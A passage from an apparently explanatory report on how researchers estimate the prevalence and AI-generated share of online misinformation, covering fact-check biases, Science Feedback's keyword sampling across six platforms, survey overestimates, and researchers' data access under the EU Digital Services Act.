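|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, 25% | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, images, 16.3% | 28% | 9% | 5% |
| EDMO, May 2026, 11% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 5.06% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

Each published figure is compatible with true shares that differ by a factor of five or more. A larger pool wouldn't narrow this range, because Chrysidis and colleagues would be just as uncertain about $r$ with ten times as many notes.

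### Which way the bias runs

Some AI items are misinformation only because AI made them. EDMO's October brief mentions clickbait videos of people or animals saving babies from danger. Fact-checkers would have nothing to check in real footage of a dog rescuing a baby, but they flag the synthetic version because it is synthetic. Researchers are therefore counting the same property that got the item into the pool. This must push up the AI share of flagged items, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

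AI fakes also seem easier to prove. In CONVEX, raters agreed on a note for 36% of the posts with AI-generated video, compared with about 30% of posts with miscaptioned or edited video. They found 81% of the notes on AI videos helpful, compared with 71% for the other types. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI output still contains visible flaws that show it is fake. Contributors also often support their notes with a verdict from a chatbot such as Grok, which makes agreement quicker but could spread the chatbot's mistakes into the labels.

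The advantage from easy proof is fairly small. The ratio for reaching agreement is about 1.2 for video and below 1.1 for images. For $r$ to reach four, the earlier steps would have to favour AI items heavily. They may do so at fact-checking organisations, where editors could find a new kind of fake more interesting than another old photograph with a false caption. The rise in Full Fact's AI checks from four to 27 could partly reflect that interest, but there must also have been more fakes to check.

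Other evidence suggests that users flag some AI-generated items late or not at all. Posts with AI-generated video waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, against 9.1 hours for miscaptioned video, and the gap for images was similar. One possible reason is that fewer people stop to question AI items. People tend to like an AI image and move on, while miscaptioned posts draw more replies and reposts relative to likes. Convincing fakes may never get a note. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported by Gulf Today, only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell whether a video online was real or AI-generated.

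AI-written text causes a separate problem that the formula doesn't cover, because people can't reliably spot it by eye. Fact-checkers may flag a false post that a chatbot wrote but not count it as AI-made. If 25 of every 100 flagged items are known to be AI-made, and a chatbot wrote ten of the other 75, the true share is 35%. Nearly all the AI posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs found contained an image or video, and most of the rest linked to AI content elsewhere, so counts like theirs include hardly any AI-written text.

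For images and video, counts based on professional fact-checks are probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two, although that is a guess. On Community Notes, the opposing biases seem closer to cancelling out. For text, all these counts are likely far too low.

### Trends, types and audiences

A biased count can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. If $r$ is 3 this month and 3 next month, a rise in the observed share means the true share has risen. But $r$ may not stay constant for long, and other things change too.

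EDMO's spring figures show how hard the trend can be to interpret. Between March and April 2026 the AI share fell by six points, and EDMO suggested that fewer big crises and OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora might explain the drop. Over the same month, the war between Israel, the US and Iran went from 39% of all fact-checks to 11%. As a hypothetical example, if AI had made 30% of the false content about the war and 14% of the rest in both months, the change of topic alone would have cut the overall AI share from 20% to 16%, which is four of the six points.

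The set of organisations also changes. Four that replied for April, including the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, are missing from May's list, and two others were added. If Deutsche Welle checks an unusually large number of AI videos, its absence would explain part of the fall from 14% to 11%.

Large differences between types are much more reliable. In CONVEX, miscaptioned images outnumber AI images by 3.7 to one, and miscaptioned videos outnumber AI videos by almost six to one. AI images could be as common as miscaptioned ones only if each was about a quarter as likely to draw a note. Slower first notes would produce a much smaller gap. So the most common kind of misleading visual content on X over those five years was almost certainly real pictures with false descriptions, although the AI share was growing quickly at the end.

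Counts of flagged items can't show how much misinformation exists. The organisations in EDMO's network publish roughly 1,600 fact-checks a month because that is what their staff can manage. If the amount of false material suddenly doubled, the number of fact-checks would hardly change.

These counts also cannot show how much AI-generated misinformation people see. If a fact-checker publishes four checks in a week, one on an AI image and three on miscaptioned videos with a million views each, AI accounts for 25% of the checks. Its share of the views would be under 0.2% if the image had 5,000 views and over 60% if it had five million.

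## Sampling what people actually see

To measure exposure, researchers have to sample what people see, including posts nobody has flagged, and then work out which are false. Science Feedback did this on six platforms for its second measurement, from October 2025.

### From 100 keywords to 500 posts

The simplest design is to pick posts at random from everything that people viewed on a platform. Only the platform can draw such a sample, and most of the posts in it would be about everyday subjects such as football or food. If misinformation made up 1% of views, a sample of 500 would contain about five false posts, a count consistent with a true share anywhere between 0.4% and 2.3%. To find enough false posts to count, Science Feedback searched for posts on its five topics, where misinformation is common.

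Fact-checkers drew up about 100 search terms in each of four languages (French, Spanish, Polish and Slovak). Half were neutral words that everyone uses, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers tried each term on at least two platforms. They kept it only if it returned recent viral posts (more than 50,000 views or 1,000 interactions) and more than half of the results were on topic. They also dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related term whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation.

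The team collected about 3.3 million posts, using different methods for different platforms. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of public posts. On X, a commercial scraping tool gathered the latest posts matching each term every day. For Facebook and Instagram, the team searched the Meta Content Library, a database that Meta opens to researchers, and could download posts only from larger accounts, such as Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers. For TikTok and YouTube, it combined data from the platforms' research interfaces with results from searches by software that imitates a user in each country.

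Keyword searches return many irrelevant posts, such as those that mention "Covid-19" only to say when something happened. The team therefore took 20,000 random posts per platform and language and used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to check each post's text or video transcript and remove celebrity gossip, sport, recipes and news from other parts of the world. Silent clips have no transcript, so this step may have removed some visual misinformation.

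The team drew 600 posts per platform and country from what remained, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. It wanted about 500 relevant posts and drew 100 extra to allow for irrelevant ones the model had missed. One fact-checker in each country labelled the whole sample. A second independently labelled a random fifth, and the two agreed on a final label wherever they had differed.

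### What weighting by views does

Suppose that post $i$ has $v_i$ views, and that $y_i$ is 1 if the post is misinformation and 0 if it isn't. The share of views that went to misinformation, the term $m$ in the chain, is

$$m = \frac{\sum v_i y_i}{\sum v_i}$$

If each post's chance of selection is $v_i / \sum v_i$, the percentage of false posts in the sample estimates $m$ without further weighting. For example, if nine false posts have 1,000 views each and one accurate post has 91,000, an unweighted sample would estimate the share of posts that are false (90%), while a view-weighted sample would estimate the share of views that went to false posts (9%).

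The weighting shifts the fact-checkers' sample heavily towards widely viewed posts. The average TikTok video that Science Feedback collected had about 23,000 views, while the average one in the labelled sample had about 300,000. On X, the averages were about 500 and 36,000. The weighting also offsets some distortions in the platforms' search engines. If a search engine ranks dubious posts low but still returns them, those with many views are likely to enter the sample anyway.

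However, weighting can't make up for posts that the search never returned. The odds formula for flagged items applies here too, with search terms in place of fact-checkers. Suppose that 10% of the views on a topic go to misinformation, and that the search terms catch 80% of those views but only 50% of the views on other posts. Misinformation's share of the collected views is then 8 out of 53, or 15%. Fact-checkers chose half of the terms partly because they led to viral misinformation, so the search seems more likely to overstate misinformation's share than to understate it. The size of the error is unknown. Those terms didn't necessarily return half of the posts, because a word like "Zelensky" turns up far more material than "Ukrainian Nazi".

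Weighting also has smaller problems. Public view counts include viewers in other countries, so a Spanish-language health video may be in the sample because of views from Mexico. A video with 5% of a platform's views should fill 25 places out of 500, but the fact-checkers presumably labelled each video only once. On X, the language model received 20,000 posts per language, on average about one in 18 of those collected. The team apparently picked them without regard to views, so most of the biggest posts were excluded before weighting. Excluding them shouldn't bias the estimate, but it makes it noisier than the published intervals suggest.

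### Six platforms, two waves

Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) reports the results of the first wave, which ran from 17 March to 13 April 2025. The table compares them with the results of the second wave, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% [17.7–22.6] | 25.0% [22.6–27.5] | +4.8 |
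| Facebook | 13.4% [11.5–15.4] | 14.9% [13.2–16.8] | +1.5 |
| YouTube | 8.5% [6.9–10.2] | 12.3% [10.6–13.9] | +3.8 |
| X | 10.6% [9.0–12.2] | 10.6% [9.0–12.2] | 0 |
| Instagram | 8.0% [6.4–9.4] | 7.7% [6.5–9.2] | −0.3 |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% [1.3–3.2] | 1.0% [0.5–1.5] | −1.3 |

The intervals account for both sampling error and labelling mistakes. For sampling error, the team redrew each sample 1,000 times from its own posts and recalculated the share each time. For labelling mistakes, it also changed labels at random, at the same rates as the second fact-checker's review had changed them. In Slovakia, for instance, the review changed the labels of 12 of the 68 double-checked posts that the first fact-checker had called abusive.

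Science Feedback found a significant rise only on TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms where its collection method changed. The second wave included data from the platforms' research interfaces, which the team didn't have for the first, so the rise could partly reflect a different set of videos. The keywords and definitions stayed the same, which makes the comparison better than most, but the two waves aren't fully comparable.

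The averages also hide big differences between countries. On TikTok, about 39% of topical posts in the French sample were misinformation, compared with about 17% in the Spanish one. Each country had its own fact-checkers, so some of the gap may come from stricter labelling in France. Nobody appears to have tested this by having two national teams label the same posts.

All of these percentages exclude irrelevant posts. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the first wave and also calculated misinformation as a share of every post the fact-checkers had labelled, including irrelevant, borderline and abusive ones. TikTok's figure fell from 20.1% to 11.2%, and YouTube's from 6.8% to 3.8%. Even these lower figures cover only posts that had matched a keyword and passed the language model's screening.

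### How far the keywords move the answer

Amarasinghe and colleagues mainly set out to measure three sources of uncertainty, first separately and then together. Most of the researchers work at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, a partner in Science Feedback's consortium.

They began with sampling error, which exists because fact-checkers label only some of the posts. They calculated it with the Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages. The interval contains every possible true share $p$ that satisfies

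$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of misinformation in the sample, $n$ is the number of posts in the denominator, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For TikTok, $\hat p$ was 20.1%, and the published shares imply that $n$ was about 1,100. This gives an interval of 17.9% to 22.6%.

The next source of error is the fact-checkers. A junior fact-checker had labelled every post and a senior one had reviewed a fifth of them, so the researchers knew how often review moved a post between three groups: misinformation, legitimate (credible or unverifiable) and everything else. They used these rates to simulate a review of the remaining posts. If the review had moved 5% of the posts in the legitimate group to misinformation, the simulation moved about 5% of the unreviewed legitimate posts too. They ran it 500 times, with slight random variation between runs. Most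 estimates of misinformation went up, which means that the junior fact-checkers had missed more misinformation than they had wrongly reported. The estimate for French posts on Facebook rose from 16.0% to 21.3%.

To measure the effect of the keywords, the researchers randomly drew search terms from their list, with replacement, until they had as many as they started with. Some terms came up more than once and others not at all. With a list of $K$ terms, the chance that a given term never comes up is $(1 - 1/K)^K$, or about 37%. They drew 500 sets of terms this way. For each set, they resampled the posts belonging to those terms 500 times, recalculating the share of misinformation each time.

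For the joint estimate, they nested the three procedures. They drew 100 sets of terms, resampled the posts 100 times for each set, and simulated the labelling 100 times for each resample. This gives a million estimates per language, and the interval covers the middle 95% of them.

| Uncertainty included | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 20.1% [17.9–22.6] | 8.7% [7.3–10.4] | 6.8% [5.4–8.4] |
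| Fact-checkers | 20.8% [19.7–21.9] | 9.1% [8.3–10.1] | 8.3% [7.5–9.2] |
| Keywords | 19.8% [12.6–25.5] | 9.1% [5.9–14.0] | 6.8% [4.4–9.5] |
| All three | 20.7% [14.8–26.9] | 9.3% [6.6–13.6] | 8.2% [5.7–11.0] |

For TikTok, including the keywords makes the interval more than twice as wide as it is with sampling error alone. For French TikTok posts, sampling error gives a range of about 38% to 49%, and all three sources of uncertainty together give 22% to 52%. The corrections for fact-checkers mostly shift the estimates, while the keywords mostly widen the intervals. Labelling four times as many posts would halve the sampling error but would not reduce the dependence on a few influential search terms. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest using several terms for each narrative and checking whether the result changes when one is left out.

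YouTube's 12.3% in October is above the top of its joint interval for the spring, so a real rise seems fairly likely. TikTok's October figure of 25.0% falls inside its spring interval, but that interval probably exaggerates the doubt about the rise, because both waves used the same keywords and some of the keyword error should cancel out in a comparison.

The method for the keywords can only reshuffle the terms that the fact-checkers picked, so it shows how much the result depends on individual terms but not whether the whole list leans towards misinformation. The researchers also treated all posts with no recorded term as if they shared a single one, so these posts stay in or drop out together, which may make some intervals too wide. They had records of which term found which post only for TikTok, X and YouTube. The Facebook and Instagram intervals hardly changed when the keywords were included,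 but those posts also came from keyword searches, so their keyword error is unmeasured and may be as large as on the other three platforms.

### Other ways of watching

Keyword samples are one of several designs, and each leaves out something that another one captures.

| Design | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword sample weighted by views | Widely seen posts on chosen topics | Posts without the search terms, and who the viewers were |
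| Random sample supplied by a platform | Posts on every topic, in their true proportions | Whatever the platform leaves out, and who the viewers were |
| Browser-tracking panel | The pages and videos that each person opened | Posts scrolled past in a feed, most use of phone apps, and people who refuse tracking |
| Data donated by users | One person's history on a platform, including the phone app | People who don't volunteer, and whatever the platform's export omits |
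| Survey | What people believe they saw | What they saw but didn't recognise or remember |

A random sample from a platform avoids the problem of keywords. In Science Feedback's study, only the LinkedIn sample was random, and it gave the lowest figure, 1.0%. But people mostly discuss work on LinkedIn, so the low figure can't all be due to the sampling.

A random sample of posts overrepresents people who post often. An account that posts 50 times a day is 50 times as likely to appear in it as an account that posts once a day. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) started from a random sample of posts on X, removed unusable accounts, and then drew 10,000 accounts with weights that correct for this bias. The weights can't add people who read but never post, though they may well be a large part of the audience.

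Tracking panels recruit volunteers who answer a survey and install software that logs what they open. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* combined a US survey of 1,059 people with about four weeks of tracking in late 2023. Low-credibility material made up about 3% of their visits to health pages on the web and 10% of their views of health videos on YouTube. The YouTube figure is close to Science Feedback's 8.5% and 12.3% for that platform, but the countries, years, topics and definitions all differ, so the match may be coincidence. The results suggest that the medium matters at least as much as the method, because the low-credibility share was about three times as high on YouTube as on the web for the same group of people.

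With data donation, users ask a platform for a copy of their own data and pass it on to researchers. In principle this is the best source for personal feeds on phones, where tracking software captures little. However, each platform decides what goes into the file. A full viewing history is far more useful than a list of likes, and a list of links is less useful once the posts behind them have disappeared. Published estimates of misinformation's share of donated feeds seem to be rare. Researchers have more often asked people to donate individual examples. In *Everyday encounters with misinformation online*, 55 Australian adults kept a digital diary in mid-2024 and took screenshots of content they considered misleading. Such a diary can't show what share of a feed is misinformation, because participants don't record the ordinary posts. It does show what people mean by "misinformation", which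 helps to explain survey results.

### Why people say half

*Risk Perceptions of Misinformation Exposure Across Platforms, Issues, Modalities, and Countries* (Hameleers and Garnier Ortiz, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 3,718 people in seven countries what percentage of the information they encountered was false or inaccurate. The average answer was 52%, and national averages ranged from 46% in the Netherlands to 57% in Mexico. Even TikTok's 25% on the five risky topics is less than half the 52% average.

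The answers can't be a count of what people saw. Respondents' estimates of disinformation also averaged 52%, though it was defined as only the deliberately deceptive part of false information and should have come out lower. In Brazil, people put disinformation at 54% and misinformation at 50%, making the part larger than the whole. Respondents also put misinformation at 47% for lower-risk sources such as newspapers and television news, only about six points below the average for social and alternative media. People who answered near the middle of the scale from 0 to 100 may just have been unable to tell. Many wrote in their comments that true and false were hard to separate and that anything could be misinformation.

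People also use the word "misinformation" more broadly than researchers do. The Australians in *Everyday encounters with misinformation online* saw mainstream news outlets as the leading source of misleading content. By that standard, a slanted headline in a national newspaper counts as misinformation, but a study that relies on a list of dubious websites would record a visit to that newspaper's site as harmless. In *What is Misinformation to You?*, Buttgereit, Hameleers and colleagues (2024) designed a study of 1,000 people to test how far this difference in definitions explains the gap. They ask participants about their everyday encounters with misinformation and why they considered the content false.

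In the seven-country survey, people with less trust in the media also gave higher estimates, as did those further to the right politically. Some people may answer this way to support their political group. *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether Americans who say they believe a falsehood are sincere or are showing such support, and the same doubt applies to people who say that most of the news is fake.

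People overestimate toxicity on social media as well as misinformation. In a survey described in Tech Newsday's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds* (2025), 1,090 US adults guessed that 43% of Reddit users regularly post highly toxic comments. Earlier research had put the figure at about 3%. A likely reason is that a few people post a great deal and their posts are memorable, so readers think more people post this way than actually do.

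People can also correct their estimates when they get better information. In a September talk, Stroud (2026) described two experiments. In one, work with local newsrooms brought people's estimates closer to the measured level and raised their trust in news. In the other, interventions including a short audit of participants' own social media and a corrective article also changed their estimates. If people change their estimates just by looking through their own feeds, the original estimates probably didn't come from careful observation.

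Skipper (2025), in *Young people underestimate their exposure to misinformation, new research shows*, reports the opposite error. Her definition includes fake products and fake lifestyle posts as well as false news, so part of the disagreement may again come from differences in what researchers count. The surveys are not entirely wrong, because most logs miss false images, misleading headlines and whatever people scroll past on their phones. Actual exposure is probably higher than the logs show, though nowhere near half.

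Another problem with surveys about AI content is that people can report only the content they recognised as AI-made. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that tests draft questionnaires on respondents simulated by a language model. One draft asked how often people had come across content made or substantially changed with AI. Simulated respondents who knew little about AI reasoned that they would be bad at spotting it and answered "rarely", while those who knew a lot answered "often". These answers show that the question mixes up exposure with the ability to detect AI content, though they are not evidence of what real people have seen. If reported exposure rose over time, people could be seeing more AI content or getting better at noticing it.

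### A low average and a heavily exposed few

In the American health study, the 10% of people with the most exposure accounted for 77% of all exposure to low-credibility content. If a fraction $g$ of people accounts for a share $s$ of the exposure, and everyone looks at the same amount of material in total, then the rate for that group is

$$\text{group rate} = \text{average rate} \times \frac{s}{g}$$

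If an average of 3% of health page visits are to dubious pages, the share for the top tenth of people would be 3% × 0.77 / 0.10, or about 23%. For everyone else, it would be 3% × 0.23 / 0.90, or under 0.8%. These figures are illustrative, because the 77% may not apply to web pages alone and some people look at far more health material than others. But they show how an average of 3% can mean that most people see very little dubious health advice while a minority sees it in nearly a quarter of their health visits.

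On Twitter around the 2016 US election, exposure was even more uneven. One percent of users accounted for 80% of exposures to dubious links. On average, they saw 80 times as many as the average user, while everyone else saw about a fifth as many as the average user. The 2016 figure covers political news sites and the 2023 figure covers health content on a different platform, so comparing them can't show whether exposure has become less concentrated.

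In the health study, people aged 60 and over had more exposure than younger people, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person browsed. Exposure was also associated with false beliefs about cancer, conspiracy thinking and visits to dubious political news sites. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who already distrust doctors may look for dubious health sites. Budak and colleagues recommend holding platforms accountable for exposure among the people who consume the most, where the risk of harm is greatest, instead of for average exposure.

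Although exposure is concentrated, nearly everyone will have seen some misinformation. Somebody who looks at 100 health pages a month, of which 0.8% are dubious, will see about ten dubious pages in a year. Surveys that ask whether people have *ever* seen any misinformation will therefore find high numbers.

When exposure is concentrated, the average per view also differs from the average per person. Suppose one user watches 900 videos, of which 30% are misinformation, and another watches 100, of which 2% are. The share per view is 27%, while the average of the two users' shares is 16%. A view-weighted sample like Science Feedback's estimates the share per view, so heavy users count for more. Its 25% for TikTok could mean that every viewer gets one misleading video in four on these topics, or that a quarter of the viewing comes from people who see almost nothing else. View counts can't distinguish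 the two. They also can't show whether the 24% of TikTok's misinformation that was made with AI goes to a broad audience or to a small group who are recommended videos of AI-generated doctors because they tend to watch them.

Panels can tell these cases apart, but they need to be large. In a panel of 1,059 people, the top tenth is about 106 people and the top hundredth is about 11. If two or three of those 11 had declined to take part, the estimate for the most exposed group could be quite different. The people with the most unusual media habits may be the least willing to let researchers track them. If so, panels would underestimate both the average and the concentration.

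## Who holds the data

Outside researchers estimate exposure from keyword searches, view counts and volunteers' browsing records. Platforms don't need to, because they can log what they show each user. They share very little of this data and have mostly set the terms for sharing it.

### Five kinds of record

| What the platform holds | Term of the chain it bears on | What outsiders use instead |
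|---|---|---|
| Which user saw which post | $V$ and $t$, and how uneven exposure is | Public view counts and small panels |
| Deleted posts | $m$ | Copies that somebody happened to save |
| Recommendation history | $V_0$ | Test accounts |
| Its own signals that AI made an item | $a$ | Fact-checkers' eyes |
| Payments to creators | $V_0$ | Guesses from public signs |

With a log of who saw what, researchers could measure $t$ instead of guessing it. They could also see whether misinformation reaches most users or mainly a few who see a lot of it.

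Recommendation history would show why a post reached people and which posts the software didn't recommend. Science Feedback found that X accounts that repeatedly post misinformation get about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings, up from about four times in the spring of 2025. It interprets this "misinformation premium" as a sign that the ranking software amplifies such accounts. But unusually devoted followers would produce the same gap, and public engagement counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

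The platforms' AI-detection signals could help estimate how much misinformation is AI-made. Fact-checkers found a visible AI label on only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation in their sample. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the detectors missed the rest or the platforms detected it but didn't label it.

How much a channel earns helps show whether it would exist without AI. Suppose the "Dr. Navarro" channel earns $40 a month. An actor would cost more, so without avatar software the channel probably wouldn't exist, and nearly all its views would be attributable to AI. Science Feedback had to infer from public signs which accounts earn money. On YouTube, 81% of eligible low-credibility channels appeared to earn money, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. On the other four platforms, there were too few public signs even for a guess.

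A platform with all five records still wouldn't know $m$, because somebody has to decide which posts are false.

### How access narrowed

Researchers used to get much of their data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz built by an academic. Facebook then cut back what outsiders could request, and so did other platforms. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that researchers often turned to browser extensions and scraping (copying data from web pages with software), and that these methods have their own biases.

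Twitter remained unusually open to researchers for a few years, which is one reason so much misinformation research is about Twitter. The company withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X later sold broad access for $5,000 a month, more than most university projects can pay.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were drawing the most reactions. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, an important improvement because CrowdTangle showed only engagement. But access is harder to get. Researchers must apply, commercial newsrooms don't qualify, and on Instagram users can download posts only from accounts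 with a verified badge or at least 25,000 followers.

### Two routes in EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main legal attempt to reverse this. It applies to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law. Researchers should therefore gain rights to data from a company that makes generative AI, as well as from companies that carry its output.

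Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that is already public on the platform. Researchers apply directly to the company. They don't need to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use it only to study "systemic risks". Under the Act, these risks include harm to civic discourse, elections and public health. The company decides, at least at first, whether an applicant qualifies, which is the weak point of this route.

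Paragraph 4 covers data that isn't public, such as impressions by user or recommendation history. Researchers apply for this data to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. If the regulator approves them as "vetted researchers", it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and it must then propose an alternative.

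This second route is very new. The delegated act, a supplementary law that sets out its procedure, came into force on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and AI features were among their main subjects. Each application goes to the regulator in the platform's home country. All six platforms that Science Feedback studied have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator could easily become a bottleneck.

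### Six requests for a random sample

Science Feedback tested the public-data route by asking all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. It began asking on 19 December 2024 and sent its latest reminder on 7 October 2025.

LinkedIn gave the research team a sample of up to 200,000 posts from personal accounts and up to 200,000 from businesses in each language. TikTok and YouTube opened their research APIs, but these return only posts that match a keyword or a date, so researchers can't use them to draw a random sample. For Facebook and Instagram, the team searched the Meta Content Library by hand twice a week.

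X refused on 9 January 2025, saying the project did not meet the Act's requirements on systemic risks. This is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, since the study was about false claims on health, war and national politics. Science Feedback appealed eight days later and applied again for its second round, but had received no reply by February 2026.

The platforms' one reasonable defence is that Paragraph 12 gives researchers access to public data but doesn't mention random samples, which a company has to draw specially. But LinkedIn drew one, so drawing them is evidently feasible. LinkedIn also had the lowest misinformation share of the six platforms, so it may have had the least to fear from the results.

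No platform shared any non-public data, including records of payments to creators. This is partly because the formal procedure for requesting such data started only two days before the study's collection period ended, but the companies could have shared it voluntarily.

### Fines and findings

Under the DSA, the European Commission first opens proceedings, then issues preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. It then either accepts binding commitments or makes a final decision. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The table shows the status of researchers' access to public data in early December 2026, based mostly on the Commission's log of its enforcement actions.

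| Platform | Proceedings opened | Position on public data | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Final decision of breach, December 2025; corrective plan accepted, July 2026 | €120 million, of which €40 million was for data access |
| Meta | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 | None |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 | None |

X's fine was the first under the Act. The Commission has since imposed larger ones on the shopping sites Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) give the split of X's fine in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* and list four failures that the Commission identified. X had read the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned independent collection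 in its contracts.

X has now promised free access, faster screening and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The deadline falls in mid-January 2027, more than three years after the case began. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan as a whole insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

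It is unclear whether the European Commission's October 2025 preliminary finding against Meta on data access still stands. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) covered access to public data as well as complaints about how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on reporting and appeals binding and closed two other parts of the investigation. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) doesn't identify those two parts. Its list of the parts that continue doesn't mention researchers' access to public data, but it does include the availability of a third-party tool for monitoring elections in real time, a question that arose from the closure of CrowdTangle.

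### What the official tools leave out

Researchers who get access may still not get the data that matters. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this with *sock puppets*, researcher-controlled accounts that scroll through a feed as a user would. Around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed showed these accounts. They then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools.

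On Instagram, the follower thresholds alone excluded 49% of the posts. Stories and live streams were missing because they disappear after 24 hours, and new material can take up to four days to reach the tools. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts, including some with millions of views, became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

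The tools also returned less about each post. TikTok's API provided 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sends to a browser, and Instagram's provided 100 of 236. The missing fields included labels from moderators, marks showing that the platform had reduced a post's reach, and AI labels. Researchers therefore couldn't use TikTok's research tool to estimate the share of AI content from the platform's own labels.

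These gaps could change a prevalence estimate substantially. Science Feedback put misinformation at 7.7% on Instagram, based on posts from larger accounts. Suppose smaller accounts receive half the views on the same topics. The true figure would be about 11% if 15% of those views went to misinformation, and about 5% if 2% did. The published interval of 6.5% to 9.2% doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

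Deleted posts are just as hard to account for. In the first wave, Amarasinghe and colleagues dropped 165 of 12,000 sampled posts, about 1.4%, because fact-checkers found them deleted. That is far below TikTok's 18% to 23%, but it leaves out posts that had already disappeared when somebody searched for them to build the sample.

### Privacy, security and cost

Platforms most often cite privacy as their reason for limiting researchers' access to data, and Cambridge Analytica shows that the concern has a basis. Replying to the Commission's October 2025 finding, TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach and pointed to changes it had already made to its data tools.

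Facebook has also cited privacy as a reason to stop research that users had agreed to. In 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw. Facebook said a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but a commission official replied publicly that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

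Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so the data can hardly have been too sensitive for vetted researchers. This argument is strong for public posts but much weaker for records of what each user saw, which can reveal a person's illnesses, religion or sexuality. Estimates of uneven exposure need those records, and it would be better to let researchers analyse them on a secure system and take away only the totals, as paragraph 4 allows.

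The companies cite security, arguing that scraping by researchers looks much like scraping by data thieves, and Musk blamed scammers' bots when he ended free access to Twitter's API. There is also a fair case for keeping AI-detection signals from the public, since people who make fakes could use them to avoid detection. But companies could still share the signals with vetted researchers, who wouldn't have to publish them. X's new terms remove a contractual ban on scraping, but X could still block researchers' software by technical means.

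For companies of this size, cost is the least convincing of the three reasons. Running an API for thousands of outside users does cost money, but drawing 200,000 random posts from a database a company already maintains should be cheap. The present arrangement also tightly limits what researchers can collect. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and Bekavac and Palmieri calculate that collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts would use all of them.

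### Research on the company's terms

Platforms publish figures about themselves, but outsiders can seldom check them. The DSA requires reports on moderation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of what platforms reported about disinformation, which found that 40% of the listed actions had an unclear geographic scope and 68% had no measure of their outcome.

Facebook's reports on its most-viewed posts show how much the choice of what to publish matters. The company released the first in August 2021, covering the spring of that year. *The New York Times* then revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier report, for the first quarter, and held it back. The most-viewed link in that report was the *Chicago Tribune* story about the vaccinated doctor's death. Facebook published the report after the *Times* article appeared, and said it had delayed the release to fix problems in the system.

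Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given academics, on the links people had viewed and shared, left out about half of its US users. The missing users were those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the mistake only because he could compare the dataset with Facebook's own report on popular posts, and the numbers didn't match.

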